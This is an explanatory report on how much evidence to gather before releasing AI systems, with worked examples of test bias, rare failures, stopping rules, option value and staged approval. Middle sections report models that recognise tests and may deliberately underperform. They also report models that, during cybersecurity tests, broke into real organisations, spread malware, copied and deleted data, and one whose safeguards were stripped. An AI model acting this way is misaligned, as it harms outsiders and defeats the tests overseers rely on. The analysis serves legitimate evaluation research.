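The hospital board's three-month test catches 80 per cent of bad triage assistants and wrongly flags 10 per cent of good ones. A real board would have to estimate these figures, which depend on how many cases the testers run, how closely the cases resemble ordinary use, whether the test measures the harm that matters, and whether the system behaves the same way in the test as it will after release.

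A test can easily measure something other than the ability it is meant to measure. Gekker and colleagues describe a test of whether a model can discover flaws in software, in which testers give it code that contains one. The model may remember the flaw if it appeared in the training data, or look it up online if it is newer. Cutting off internet access prevents the lookup, but then the test no longer resembles a real attack, because real attackers are online.

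Some harms don't appear in a model's outputs. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a railway company that uses an AI tool to rank job applicants. Recruiters under pressure may default to the names at the top, so the order of the list can influence hiring as well as the scores. The company could check the scores before release, but it would have to watch recruiters at work to learn how they use the list. Holmes and colleagues advise buyers to separate the questions they can answer before release from those that require observing the tool in use, and to do this before choosing any tests.

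### Why a bigger sample does not cure bias

A larger sample reduces chance error, but it does not reduce any difference between the test and real use. Welton and Ades (2012), in *Research Decisions in the Face of Heterogeneity*, raise this as a basic problem for calculating the value of research. When results vary between settings, analysts have to decide how a new study's data relate to the quantity in their decision model.

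The effect on a study's EVSI can be large. Suppose the board now allows for a range of outcomes instead of just a good or a bad assistant. Its uncertainty about the annual gain follows a bell curve centred on £4 million, with a standard deviation of £6 million, so there is about a 25 per cent chance that the assistant does more harm than good. A study would move the board's best estimate, and the standard deviation of that movement is

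s = σ² / √(σ² + b² + v/n)

Here σ is the board's initial standard deviation, b is the standard deviation of the unknown bias, and v/n is the variance due to chance in a study of n patients. With m for the expected gain of £4 million, the value of the study is

EVSI = s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. As n grows, v/n shrinks towards zero but b² stays the same. The table assumes that chance error has a standard deviation of £6 million in a trial of 1,000 patients. The last column adds an unknown bias with the same standard deviation, perhaps because nurses take more care over their notes during a trial.

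| Patients in the trial | EVSI per year, no bias | EVSI per year, unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | £390,000 | £210,000 |
| 10,000 | £820,000 | £370,000 |
| 100,000 | £900,000 | £390,000 |
| Unlimited | £910,000 | £390,000 |

A biased trial with unlimited patients is worth no more than an unbiased trial with 1,000. Expanding the board's planned biased trial from 10,000 patients to 100,000 would add only about £20,000 a year to its value. Halving the standard deviation of the bias would add about £280,000, so the board should spend any extra money on making the trial more realistic.

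Only the unpredictable part of the bias matters here. If the board knew that trials overstate the gain by £2 million, it could subtract £2 million from their estimate.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare failure. If a failure has probability p on each case, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testers who see no failures in n cases can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/n.

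If a silent trial of 3,000 patients produces no fatal errors, the fatal error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 180 a year across the hospital group's 180,000 annual visits. Running the trial on all 45,000 patients who arrive in three months, again with no fatal errors, would lower that upper limit to 1 in 15,000, or 12 a year. A single fatal error in a trial of n patients would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need 58 per cent more patients to make the same claim.

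The cases also have to be independent. If testers ask a model 200 questions ten times each and none of the 2,000 answers is a failure, the formula gives a limit of 0.15 per cent. But if the model always fails on certain kinds of question and never on others, the repeats add no information, so the testers have only 200 independent cases and the limit is 1.5 per cent.

Road deaths show how impractical this can become. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe. If R is the chance of completing a mile without a death and C is the required level of confidence, the number of failure-free miles is

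n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Showing with 95 per cent confidence (C) that cars are at least 99.9999989 per cent reliable per mile (R) would take about 275 million miles of driving without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculation for more common events and for harder questions.

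| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

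Safer cars cause fewer deaths, so it takes longer to measure their death rate. Small improvements are even harder to confirm. Showing that self-driving cars cause 5 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers would take 215 billion miles, or almost 10,000 years for the same fleet.

The 95 per cent standard is a convention. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50 per cent confidence for components, which would reduce the 275 million miles to about 64 million. A regulator that compared expected benefits and harms might reasonably permit release with less evidence than that. It could use crash data, since crashes are about 170 times as common as deaths. But crashes are a good guide to deaths only if the usual ratio between them holds, and self-driving cars might have fewer minor collisions without having fewer fatal ones.

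Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot establish safety before release. They recommended adding methods such as simulation and pilot studies, and writing regulations that can change as evidence arrives. When they wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, has since built most of its safety record by carrying passengers.

### Stopping when the score is precise

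For more common outcomes, testers may collect more data than they need. They usually fix the number of trials in advance and ask each question equally often, even after the score has stabilised. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an open-source package from the UK government's AI Security Institute. As results arrive, optstop calculates a 97 per cent credible interval, a range that should contain the true score with 97 per cent probability. It stops testing when that range is narrower than five percentage points, or when further trials barely narrow it. It can stop repeating a single question or end a whole task.

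Pilditch tested the package in nine settings, covering three types of score (right or wrong, graded from 0 to 10, and continuous) at low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions, each asked ten times, for a total of roughly 2,000 trials. The software ran every trial and recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the full and shortened versions of the same run. Stopping early would have cut the number of trials by 57 to 97 per cent, and by 81 per cent on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would have changed the score by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

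The savings were smallest for right-or-wrong answers, averaging 73 per cent, because each answer carries so little information. A team that had planned fewer repeats would also have saved less. In a separate simulation of right-or-wrong scores, optstop's intervals should have contained the true value 94 per cent of the time but did so only about 80 per cent of the time.

Stopping early is riskiest when a model almost never succeeds, because a few more trials might reveal a dangerous ability that it shows only occasionally. When the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before applying the stopping rule, so testing stops only if the actual interval is narrower than one percentage point. The lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5 per cent, so none of them triggered this adjustment, but Pilditch tested it separately.

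The extra caution is useful but limited. By the arithmetic for rare failures, about 350 independent trials without a success would satisfy it, although optstop's fuller statistical model might require a different number. That would leave open a success rate of up to 1 per cent, which is far too high if one success in 10,000 attempts would be a disaster. The rule also applies only to low scores, so a triage assistant that is right 99.9 per cent of the time would get no extra trials, even though the board most needs to know about its rare errors. The board could fix this by counting each dangerous error as a "success".

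A decision does not always require a precise score. Suppose the board will release the assistant if its accuracy is above 90 per cent. If early results put the accuracy between 94 and 100 per cent, the board can stop testing, even though optstop would continue. If they put it between 88 and 92 per cent, optstop would stop testing before the board knows whether the accuracy is above 90 per cent.

A rule based on the value of the decision, like the one Flight and colleagues describe, compares the expected benefit of each further result with its cost. Using such a rule means accepting some risk of a different decision if the saving is large enough. When Forster and colleagues applied one to the British shoulder-surgery trial, they found that the trial would have stopped with about 14 per cent fewer patients and led to the same recommendation. Across resampled versions of the data, the recommendation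 was the same 92 per cent of the time.

Pilditch distinguishes precision-based rules, which suit evaluators who want to describe how well a model performs, from rules for deciding between competing hypotheses. Precision is a sensible target for a published score because readers will use it for many decisions the testers can't foresee. A board with only one decision to make should base the amount of testing on the value of that decision.

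### How much testing a regulator should require

A regulator has to decide how much testing to require when someone else pays for it. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the systemic risks their models may pose. EU law also requires the regulator's demands to be proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain what this could mean for AI tests. Their article in *Science* grew out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, where several of them work, though they write in a personal capacity.

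To be proportionate, a required test must be suitable, necessary and balanced. A suitable test provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest judging this by whether the test is realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk in question and scientifically rigorous. A test is necessary if any less burdensome test would be less effective, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time and any intrusion into the provider's business.

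They recommend starting with cheap tests, such as multiple-choice questions. A model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed at the real one, so the regulator may be able to stop there. If the model does well or the results are unclear, the regulator can require more demanding tests until it is confident enough in its estimate of the risk.

Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three tests of whether a model could help somebody find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is the least burdensome. It shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw, so failure is reassuring but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to security experts' working conditions and covers more stages of an attack, but it takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and gives the strongest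 statistical guarantees, but it appears to cost the most to run. All three can count as necessary, because each can provide a level of information that neither of the others can provide with less burden. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval at first and move on to the others only if it found signs of higher risk.

The comparison gives no figures for the burden of a test or the information it provides. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how much information a test must provide to be suitable, when two tests are equally effective, or how to weigh information against burden. So for now, a regulator and a provider could both accept the framework and still disagree about almost any test.

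Calculating the expected value of sample information (EVSI) could fill part of this gap. It would also show that a test's value depends on the planned release, since the same test may be worth far more before a company publishes a model's weights than before it offers the model on its own servers. But the calculation requires estimates of how likely serious cyber misuse is and how much harm it would do, and both would be rough.

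### Systems that recognise tests

Starting with cheap tests works only if a model that fails them was trying to pass. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and such a model might deliberately underperform. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. Each model judged 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The AUC, here the chance that a model rates a test transcript as more test-like than a real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did best.

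Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise tests when asked. They did not examine whether models consider unprompted that they might be in a test, or act on it. Recognising a test could bias the result in either direction, because a model might behave well if it expects somebody to check, or badly if it expects no real consequences.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In one task, *Value Leakage* (2026) added a note to each prompt telling the model that the prompt was part of an evaluation. This greatly reduced the influence of the model's own values on its answers for almost all the models tested. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing a model's written remarks about being in a test had at most a small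 effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. It also cites an experiment in which the effects varied in size and direction from model to model. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

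Testers can use the method from *Value Leakage* by running the same test with and without a label that explicitly identifies it as a test. If the label changes the results, they should not assume that the unlabelled results describe ordinary use. If the results stay the same, this is only weak reassurance, because the model may have recognised the test without the label.

A larger sample doesn't help when an AI system recognises a test, because that recognition biases the results. Suppose a quarter of bad triage assistants would recognise the board's test and behave like good ones. The test's detection rate would fall from 80 to about 63 per cent, and its value in the original two-outcome example would fall from £2.4 million to £1.7 million a year. A silent trial largely avoids this problem, because the assistant receives real patients' details just as it would after release. Silent trials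 are much harder to arrange for an AI agent that takes actions, because its actions on real systems would have real effects.

### Tests that cause harm

In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published an assessment of all four. One outside company had built all the tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. As is standard in such tests, the models also ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic adds to its released versions.

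The damage went well beyond the test environment. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target, copied its user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

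Anthropic's earlier tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. But one result had hinted at a problem. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that teach a model to respect limits, for example by accepting failure when a task is impossible, and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs, and staff found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now believes that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

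After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates may not carry over to real use, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and, in every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. Recognising the test may have made the models behave worse in this case.

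A tester should count possible harm to outsiders as part of the cost of a test. A test with a 1 per cent chance of causing £100 million of damage has an expected cost of £1 million, on top of staff and computing. The test may still be worthwhile, but the people at risk usually have no say in it and gain nothing directly from the results.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the four incidents. But isolation also makes a test less realistic, and some testers choose to give models internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. The institute had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the live internet during one of its own cybersecurity tests, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

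## Costs that withdrawal cannot recover and the value of waiting

An irrecoverable cost is a cost or harm caused by release that later withdrawal does not undo. Examples include money spent on installation and training, an injury to a patient, and the difficulty of getting staff to give up a tool they rely on. Stopping a test can leave similar losses, such as user data that the model has already copied. When irrecoverable costs are large, an organisation may do better to wait, even if the system looks good on average. The option value of waiting is what the organisation gains by delaying a commitment until some of the uncertainty is resolved.

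### Waiting when nobody runs a study

The EVPI and EVSI measure the value of evidence that somebody has to collect, but some uncertainty resolves without research. A hospital board may learn next year whether a rival product is cheaper, or whether the supplier of its patient records system will keep supporting the triage assistant. Claxton and colleagues therefore ask separately whether research is worthwhile, whether time alone will resolve any of the uncertainty, and whether approval would commit irrecoverable costs.

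Walker and colleagues illustrate the value of waiting with a new treatment that would be in use for ten years. Its value depends on something that research can't reveal, such as the future price of generic drugs. There is a 50 per cent chance that the treatment gains one QALY a year compared with current practice, and a 50 per cent chance that it loses half a QALY a year. Introducing it also takes an investment that displaces two QALYs of other care. Adopting it now is worth, on average,

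0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 − 2 = 0.5 QALYs.

Suppose the payer will know the price after a year. If it waits, it adopts the treatment only if the price is favourable, and gains nine years of benefit minus the investment, or seven QALYs. Otherwise it spends and loses nothing. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 QALYs, so the option to wait is worth three QALYs, even though nobody has run a study. Walker and colleagues credit this reasoning to Palmer and Smith (2000) and Eckermann and Willan (2008).

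The figure of 0.5 QALYs applies if a payer who adopts now keeps the treatment for all ten years, even after learning that it does more harm than good. A payer who could withdraw it after a year would do better, as the middle row of this table shows.

| Plan | Favourable price | Unfavourable price | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now and keep for ten years | 8 | −7 | 0.5 |
| Adopt now, withdraw after a year if the price is unfavourable | 8 | −2.5 | 2.75 |
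| Wait a year, then decide | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |

Most of the three QALYs therefore come from avoiding nine years of a bad treatment, which withdrawal would also achieve. Waiting is only 0.75 QALYs better than adopting with a real willingness to withdraw, and that advantage comes entirely from the investment. Without the investment, adopting now and withdrawing if necessary would be 0.25 QALYs better than waiting.

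This gives a simple rule for a payer who would withdraw a bad treatment. It should wait if

chance of withdrawal × irrecoverable cost > net benefit expected during the wait.

Here the left side is 0.5 × 2 = 1 QALY and the right side is 0.25. The rule assumes that the payer learns the same thing at the same speed whether or not it adopts, which is often not true of AI.

Price affects both sides of the decision. Walker and colleagues point out that patients lose more from delay when the price is lower, because the treatment they are waiting for is better value. Claxton and colleagues add that once a payer accounts for uncertainty and irrecoverable costs, the price at which it should approve a treatment outright is always lower than the price at which the treatment breaks even on average. A hospital board could use the same argument to ask an AI supplier to refund the installation costs if the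 board withdraws the system within a year. The refund would protect the hospitals' budget, but somebody would still have paid for the wasted work, and any harm to patients could not be reversed.

### What remains after an AI system is withdrawn

Some harm is done before anyone considers withdrawing the model. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) cite public reports that the attacker used an AI hacking tool developed in China and powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Restricting the model now might prevent another attack, but it would not undo these breaches.

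Restricting a model does not affect copies that people have already downloaded, and those people can remove its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees' report describes a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that refused about 95 per cent of harmful requests before somebody spent an estimated $4,400 weakening its safeguards, and between 3 and 6 per cent afterwards. A developer that publishes weights should therefore judge the release by what the model could do without its safeguards.

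A company may also rebuild its work around a model. The House report of November 2026 followed a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. The two committee chairmen compare these models with network equipment from China's Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned against it in 2012, because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

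In the report's foreword, the chairmen write that replacing AI models "can take months of work". They use "years" and "billions" to describe what happened with earlier technologies, but *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report as warning that removing Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the delivery company DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models into more than trivial use. DoorDash told the investigators that one model, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months to replace, but that it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately.

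The claims from DoorDash and the chairmen are compatible, though DoorDash has a reason to sound flexible and the chairmen have a reason to sound alarmed. A company that knows where it uses its models can replace them in months. A government trying to remove them from a whole economy must first find them, which is hard because companies can adapt and rename a model before building it into other products. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only because an independent developer recognised it. A buyer can make a model easier to replace by recording which processes use it and testing a substitute in advance.

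Users can become attached to a model too. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed an older one, GPT-4o, for most users. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the following Tuesday that GPT-4o was back. VentureBeat reports that he also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

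Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27 per cent expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a companion, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. The posts all used the protest's hashtag and came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some people objected but not how common the objections were among ChatGPT's users.

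OpenAI did eventually retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, on 13 February 2026. Announcing the decision two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered more of the warmth people had missed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again, but this time the company went ahead. Six months and a better substitute had evidently made withdrawal easier. A developer that discovers a serious harm may not have six months, because users remain exposed to the harm until the model is withdrawn. OpenAI was replacing a product, so its retreat in August is weak evidence of whether it would have restored a model that it had removed as dangerous.

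### The case for slow adoption

Expanding slowly can make sense even when a technology is probably good, if its release may be irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back.

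A sector should adopt the new technology when the extra output it would gain now is greater than

μ × λ × η × the loss from being stuck.

Here μ is the current chance that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is going to happen, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it outperforms the old one. Like the rule for the payer, this rule compares the gain from acting now with the chance of a permanent loss.

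In their numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck. Multiplying the three terms gives only 0.5 per cent a year, but being stuck is permanent and would cost even the least exposed sector the equivalent of 50 years of current output. The new technology would therefore have to produce 25 per cent more than the old one before the first sector should switch.

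Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. After 20 such years, μ falls from 20 to about 8 per cent, and the advantage that the least exposed sector needs falls to about a tenth. More dangerous uses should wait longer. Every sector should have adopted the new technology after about 40 years if its growth rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's, and after almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points higher. Faster progress slows adoption here because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

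These are only illustrations. The starting probability is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. When damages are smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption. The order of adoption is the result that applies best to an individual release. A developer that expands step by step should begin with the uses where being unable to withdraw the system would do the least harm, which may not be the most profitable ones.

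### When people learn only by using a system

Waiting helps only if something becomes clearer in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite assumption, that harms are discovered only through use.

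In Gans's two-period model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first period, and the chance of noticing a harmful system equals the share of possible uses adopted. Suppose that full use of a good system gains 1 unit per period, full use of a harmful one loses 2, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the system is harmful. One period of full use is then worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so a planner who could learn nothing from it would refuse the system. But full use in the first period reveals whether the system is harmful. If the planner can then withdraw a harmful system, the second period is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and the two periods together are worth 0.4. The planner should therefore accept the expected loss in the first period.

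The next table uses the same gains and losses to show how much the planner should adopt in the first period. The figures ignore discounting and are calculated directly from the model's payoffs, because a few of the formulas in Gans's January 2024 manuscript do not follow from those payoffs.

| Chance that the system is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
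|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | All uses | All uses | 58% of uses |
| 35% | None | All uses | 46% of uses |
| 40% | None | All uses | None |
| 60% | None | None | None |

When adoption is irreversible, the possibility of learning moves planners towards adopting an AI system for some uses rather than all or none. At a 30 per cent chance of harm, an optimist who would otherwise adopt it everywhere withholds it from about two-fifths of uses. At 35 per cent, a mild pessimist who would otherwise refuse it tries it in nearly half. Irreversibility favours caution in both Gans's model and Acemoglu and Lensman's, which differ instead on whether learning depends on use.

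Whether an AI system's fault can be found before release depends on the fault. A silent trial was enough to expose the Toronto model's fault, but only use can show whether recruiters defer to an AI ranking. Gans likewise expects laboratory tests to work less well when AI interacts with human behaviour. In an intermediate case, a hospital can learn from other hospitals' use of a system before using it itself. Each hospital then has a reason to let the others go first, but none can learn this way if they all wait.

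Gans's case for early adoption depends on noticing harm when it occurs. In the example with a 40 per cent chance of harm, suppose that full use reveals a harmful system only some of the time, and that the planner keeps using any system not found to be harmful. Early adoption is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is above 50 per cent. A developer who argues for learning by use should therefore have to show that its monitoring is likely enough to detect harm.

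The model may also overestimate how much use is necessary. If an assistant makes a recognisable error once in every 1,000 patients, a department with 15,000 patients a quarter is almost certain to see it. Putting the assistant in two more departments would expose more patients to the error but add very little information. Staged release has the clearest advantage when faults are this common.

### What waiting costs

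Delay can also cause harm that cannot be undone. If triage misses a patient's emergency that the assistant would have caught, introducing the assistant the following year does not help that patient.

*The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report by Kalra and Groves (2017), estimated this cost for driverless cars. It compared allowing the cars onto the market when they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. In nearly all the scenarios, earlier introduction saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades, because the cars would prevent some deaths from the start and could keep improving while in use.

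This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection from a system that is already better than what it would replace, but it does not help much with a system that may be worse. Kalra and Groves vary how safe the cars must be, but a regulator also has to decide how sure it must be that they meet that standard. Kalra and Paddock's calculations show how hard it is to become sure from test-driving. A car that appears 10 per cent safer than a human driver could easily be 10 per cent more dangerous, and releasing it would then cause extra deaths from the first day. If public reaction to a series of early crashes led to a ban, people could also lose the benefits of later, much safer cars.

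In the rule for the payer, the lives saved by early release belong on the right-hand side, as part of the net benefit expected during the wait. This number should be an average over the good and bad possibilities. Supporters of release tend to count the lives a good system would save, while opponents count those a bad one would take, and using either count alone gives the wrong answer.

### When one possible harm is catastrophic

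Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now or in a year. Publishing now would bring £50 million of benefits that a year's delay would lose for good, but there is a small chance that somebody will use the model to cause £1 trillion of harm. If delay would certainly prevent that harm, perhaps because defenders would have time to repair the software that an attacker would exploit, the developer should wait whenever the chance of catastrophe is above

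£50 million / £1 trillion = 1 in 20,000.

If delay has only a one in ten chance of preventing the harm, the threshold rises to 1 in 2,000. A delay that changes nothing only postpones the catastrophe by a year, so anyone who proposes waiting should say what will happen in the meantime.

No test can show directly that the risk is below such a threshold. By the rule for rare failures, it would take 60,000 independent releases without a catastrophe to show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance is below 1 in 20,000. The developer has to estimate the risk from smaller pieces of evidence, such as whether the model can carry out each step of an attack, how many people would try, and how well defences would work. Experts' estimates could differ by a factor of 100, which would be enough to reverse the decision. Calculating the threshold is still useful, because it is easier to argue about whether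 a risk is above 1 in 20,000 than to agree on the size of the risk.

Learning by use is also less appealing when the first clear signal may be the catastrophe itself. Gans's planner can accept a harmful system for one period because the loss is bearable and the second period makes up for it. Monitored release can reduce a catastrophic risk only if smaller incidents come first and people act on them. A failed attack might provide a warning, but once the weights are public, the developer can do little in response except warn others.

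A developer's own losses give it too little reason to be careful. If the company can lose at most £10 billion before going bankrupt, its private threshold is 1 in 200, a hundred times higher than society's. Acemoglu and Lensman also conclude that firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too quickly and sometimes in the wrong order. They suggest taxing each use by the difference between the expected harm to society and the expected harm to the firm. Where a regulator can't set a separate tax for each use, it could ban the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen far enough.

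All these calculations treat a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing £1 trillion as equivalent to a certain loss of £50 million. Many people would pay more than that to avoid the gamble, and for them the threshold should be lower. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption does not depend on this aversion to risk, because their planner does not have it. They cite work by the economist Charles Jones on AI that could cause human extinction. In that work, the best choice depends heavily on how averse people are to risk and on whether there is a limit to how much good extra consumption can do.

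Treating the loss as infinite would not help to choose between release and waiting if both carried some chance of catastrophe. Even a tiny chance would rule out release, but a tiny chance of a different catastrophe, such as a pandemic that the model could have helped to stop, would also rule out waiting. A more workable approach is to set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, discard any option that exceeds it, and choose among the rest by net benefit. Somebody still has to set the maximum and defend the probability estimates, and the people who would suffer the harm have a better claim to set it than the company that would profit from the release.

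## Approval with research and approval only in research

A hospital board that wants more evidence about the triage assistant can restrict it to a study or let everyone use it while the research continues. In *A comprehensive algorithm for approval of health technologies*, Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016) call the first option "only in research" (OIR) and the second "approval with research" (AWR). Their seven questions lead a health payer to OIR, AWR, plain approval or rejection.

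OIR differs from AWR in requiring people to join the study to get the treatment. An OIR study is usually a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives the new treatment, while an AWR study typically follows patients through a register. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Informing a decision framework*, the longer report behind the seven questions, acknowledge that the distinction is not always clear. If a payer covers a treatment in only one region, and only for patients who send their data to a register, the arrangement is closer to OIR.

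The distinction is even less clear for AI services, because a developer can record what every user does. A service released this way meets the literal definition of OIR, since nobody can use it without contributing data. But for a release decision it counts as AWR, because the study does not limit how many people the system can harm and has no comparison group of people without the system.

Plain approval gives access without requiring further evidence. Rejection gives no access, but the payer can reverse the decision later, so Claxton and colleagues do not treat delay as a separate option.

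A price discount makes a technology better value but provides no evidence about how well it works. In the triage example, testing first was worth £4.6 million more than immediate release, and the supplier would have to cut its price by about £5.1 million a year to close that gap. If it currently charges less than that, the board should test first even if the supplier offers the assistant for free. Claxton and colleagues similarly argue that OIR or rejection can be right for a treatment even at a price of zero when there is enough doubt about its benefits or harms. In less extreme cases, a smaller discount can change the decision. A manufacturer can therefore accept OIR at a higher price, offer a lower price for wider access, or do the research before launch.

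### The seven questions

The questions come in a fixed order, and early answers can make later ones unnecessary.

1. Does the technology look worthwhile on average? A yes is not enough for approval, and a no rules out only plain approval.

2. Would approval commit significant irrecoverable costs? Ordinary accounting can hide them. Suppose that connecting the assistant to the hospitals' records and training the staff costs £8 million. Spread over three years and 540,000 visits, this looks like about £15 a visit. If the board withdraws the assistant after three months, however, it has already spent about £7.3 million on visits in which nobody will use it.

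3. Does more research seem worthwhile? This is a first check, for which the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) gives an upper limit. If existing evidence leaves little doubt, the payer can usually approve or reject without going further.

4. Is the research possible after approval? For a technology that looks like a bad buy, the question is whether the research is possible without approval.

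5. Will other uncertainties resolve over time? The price may fall, or a better product may arrive. If the supplier plans to replace the assistant's model in four months, a six-month study would report on a product that no longer exists.

6. Are the benefits of the research greater than its costs? The payer now has to consider how likely somebody is to do the study, when it would report and how much of the uncertainty it would remove.

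7. Are the benefits of approval greater than its costs? These costs can include evidence that future patients lose because approval makes a trial impossible, as well as money that the payer cannot get back.

The next table shows where the answers lead.

| Average net benefit and research | No significant irrecoverable costs | Significant irrecoverable costs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive; research not worth its cost | Approve | Approve, or reject for now if other uncertainty will resolve |
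| Positive; research possible after approval | AWR | AWR or OIR |
| Positive; research impossible after approval | OIR if the evidence is worth more than early access; otherwise approve | The same choice, but OIR is more likely |
| Negative; research not worth its cost | Reject | Reject |
| Negative; research possible without approval | OIR | OIR |
| Negative; research impossible without approval | AWR if the evidence is worth more than the expected loss; otherwise reject | The same choice, but rejection is more likely |

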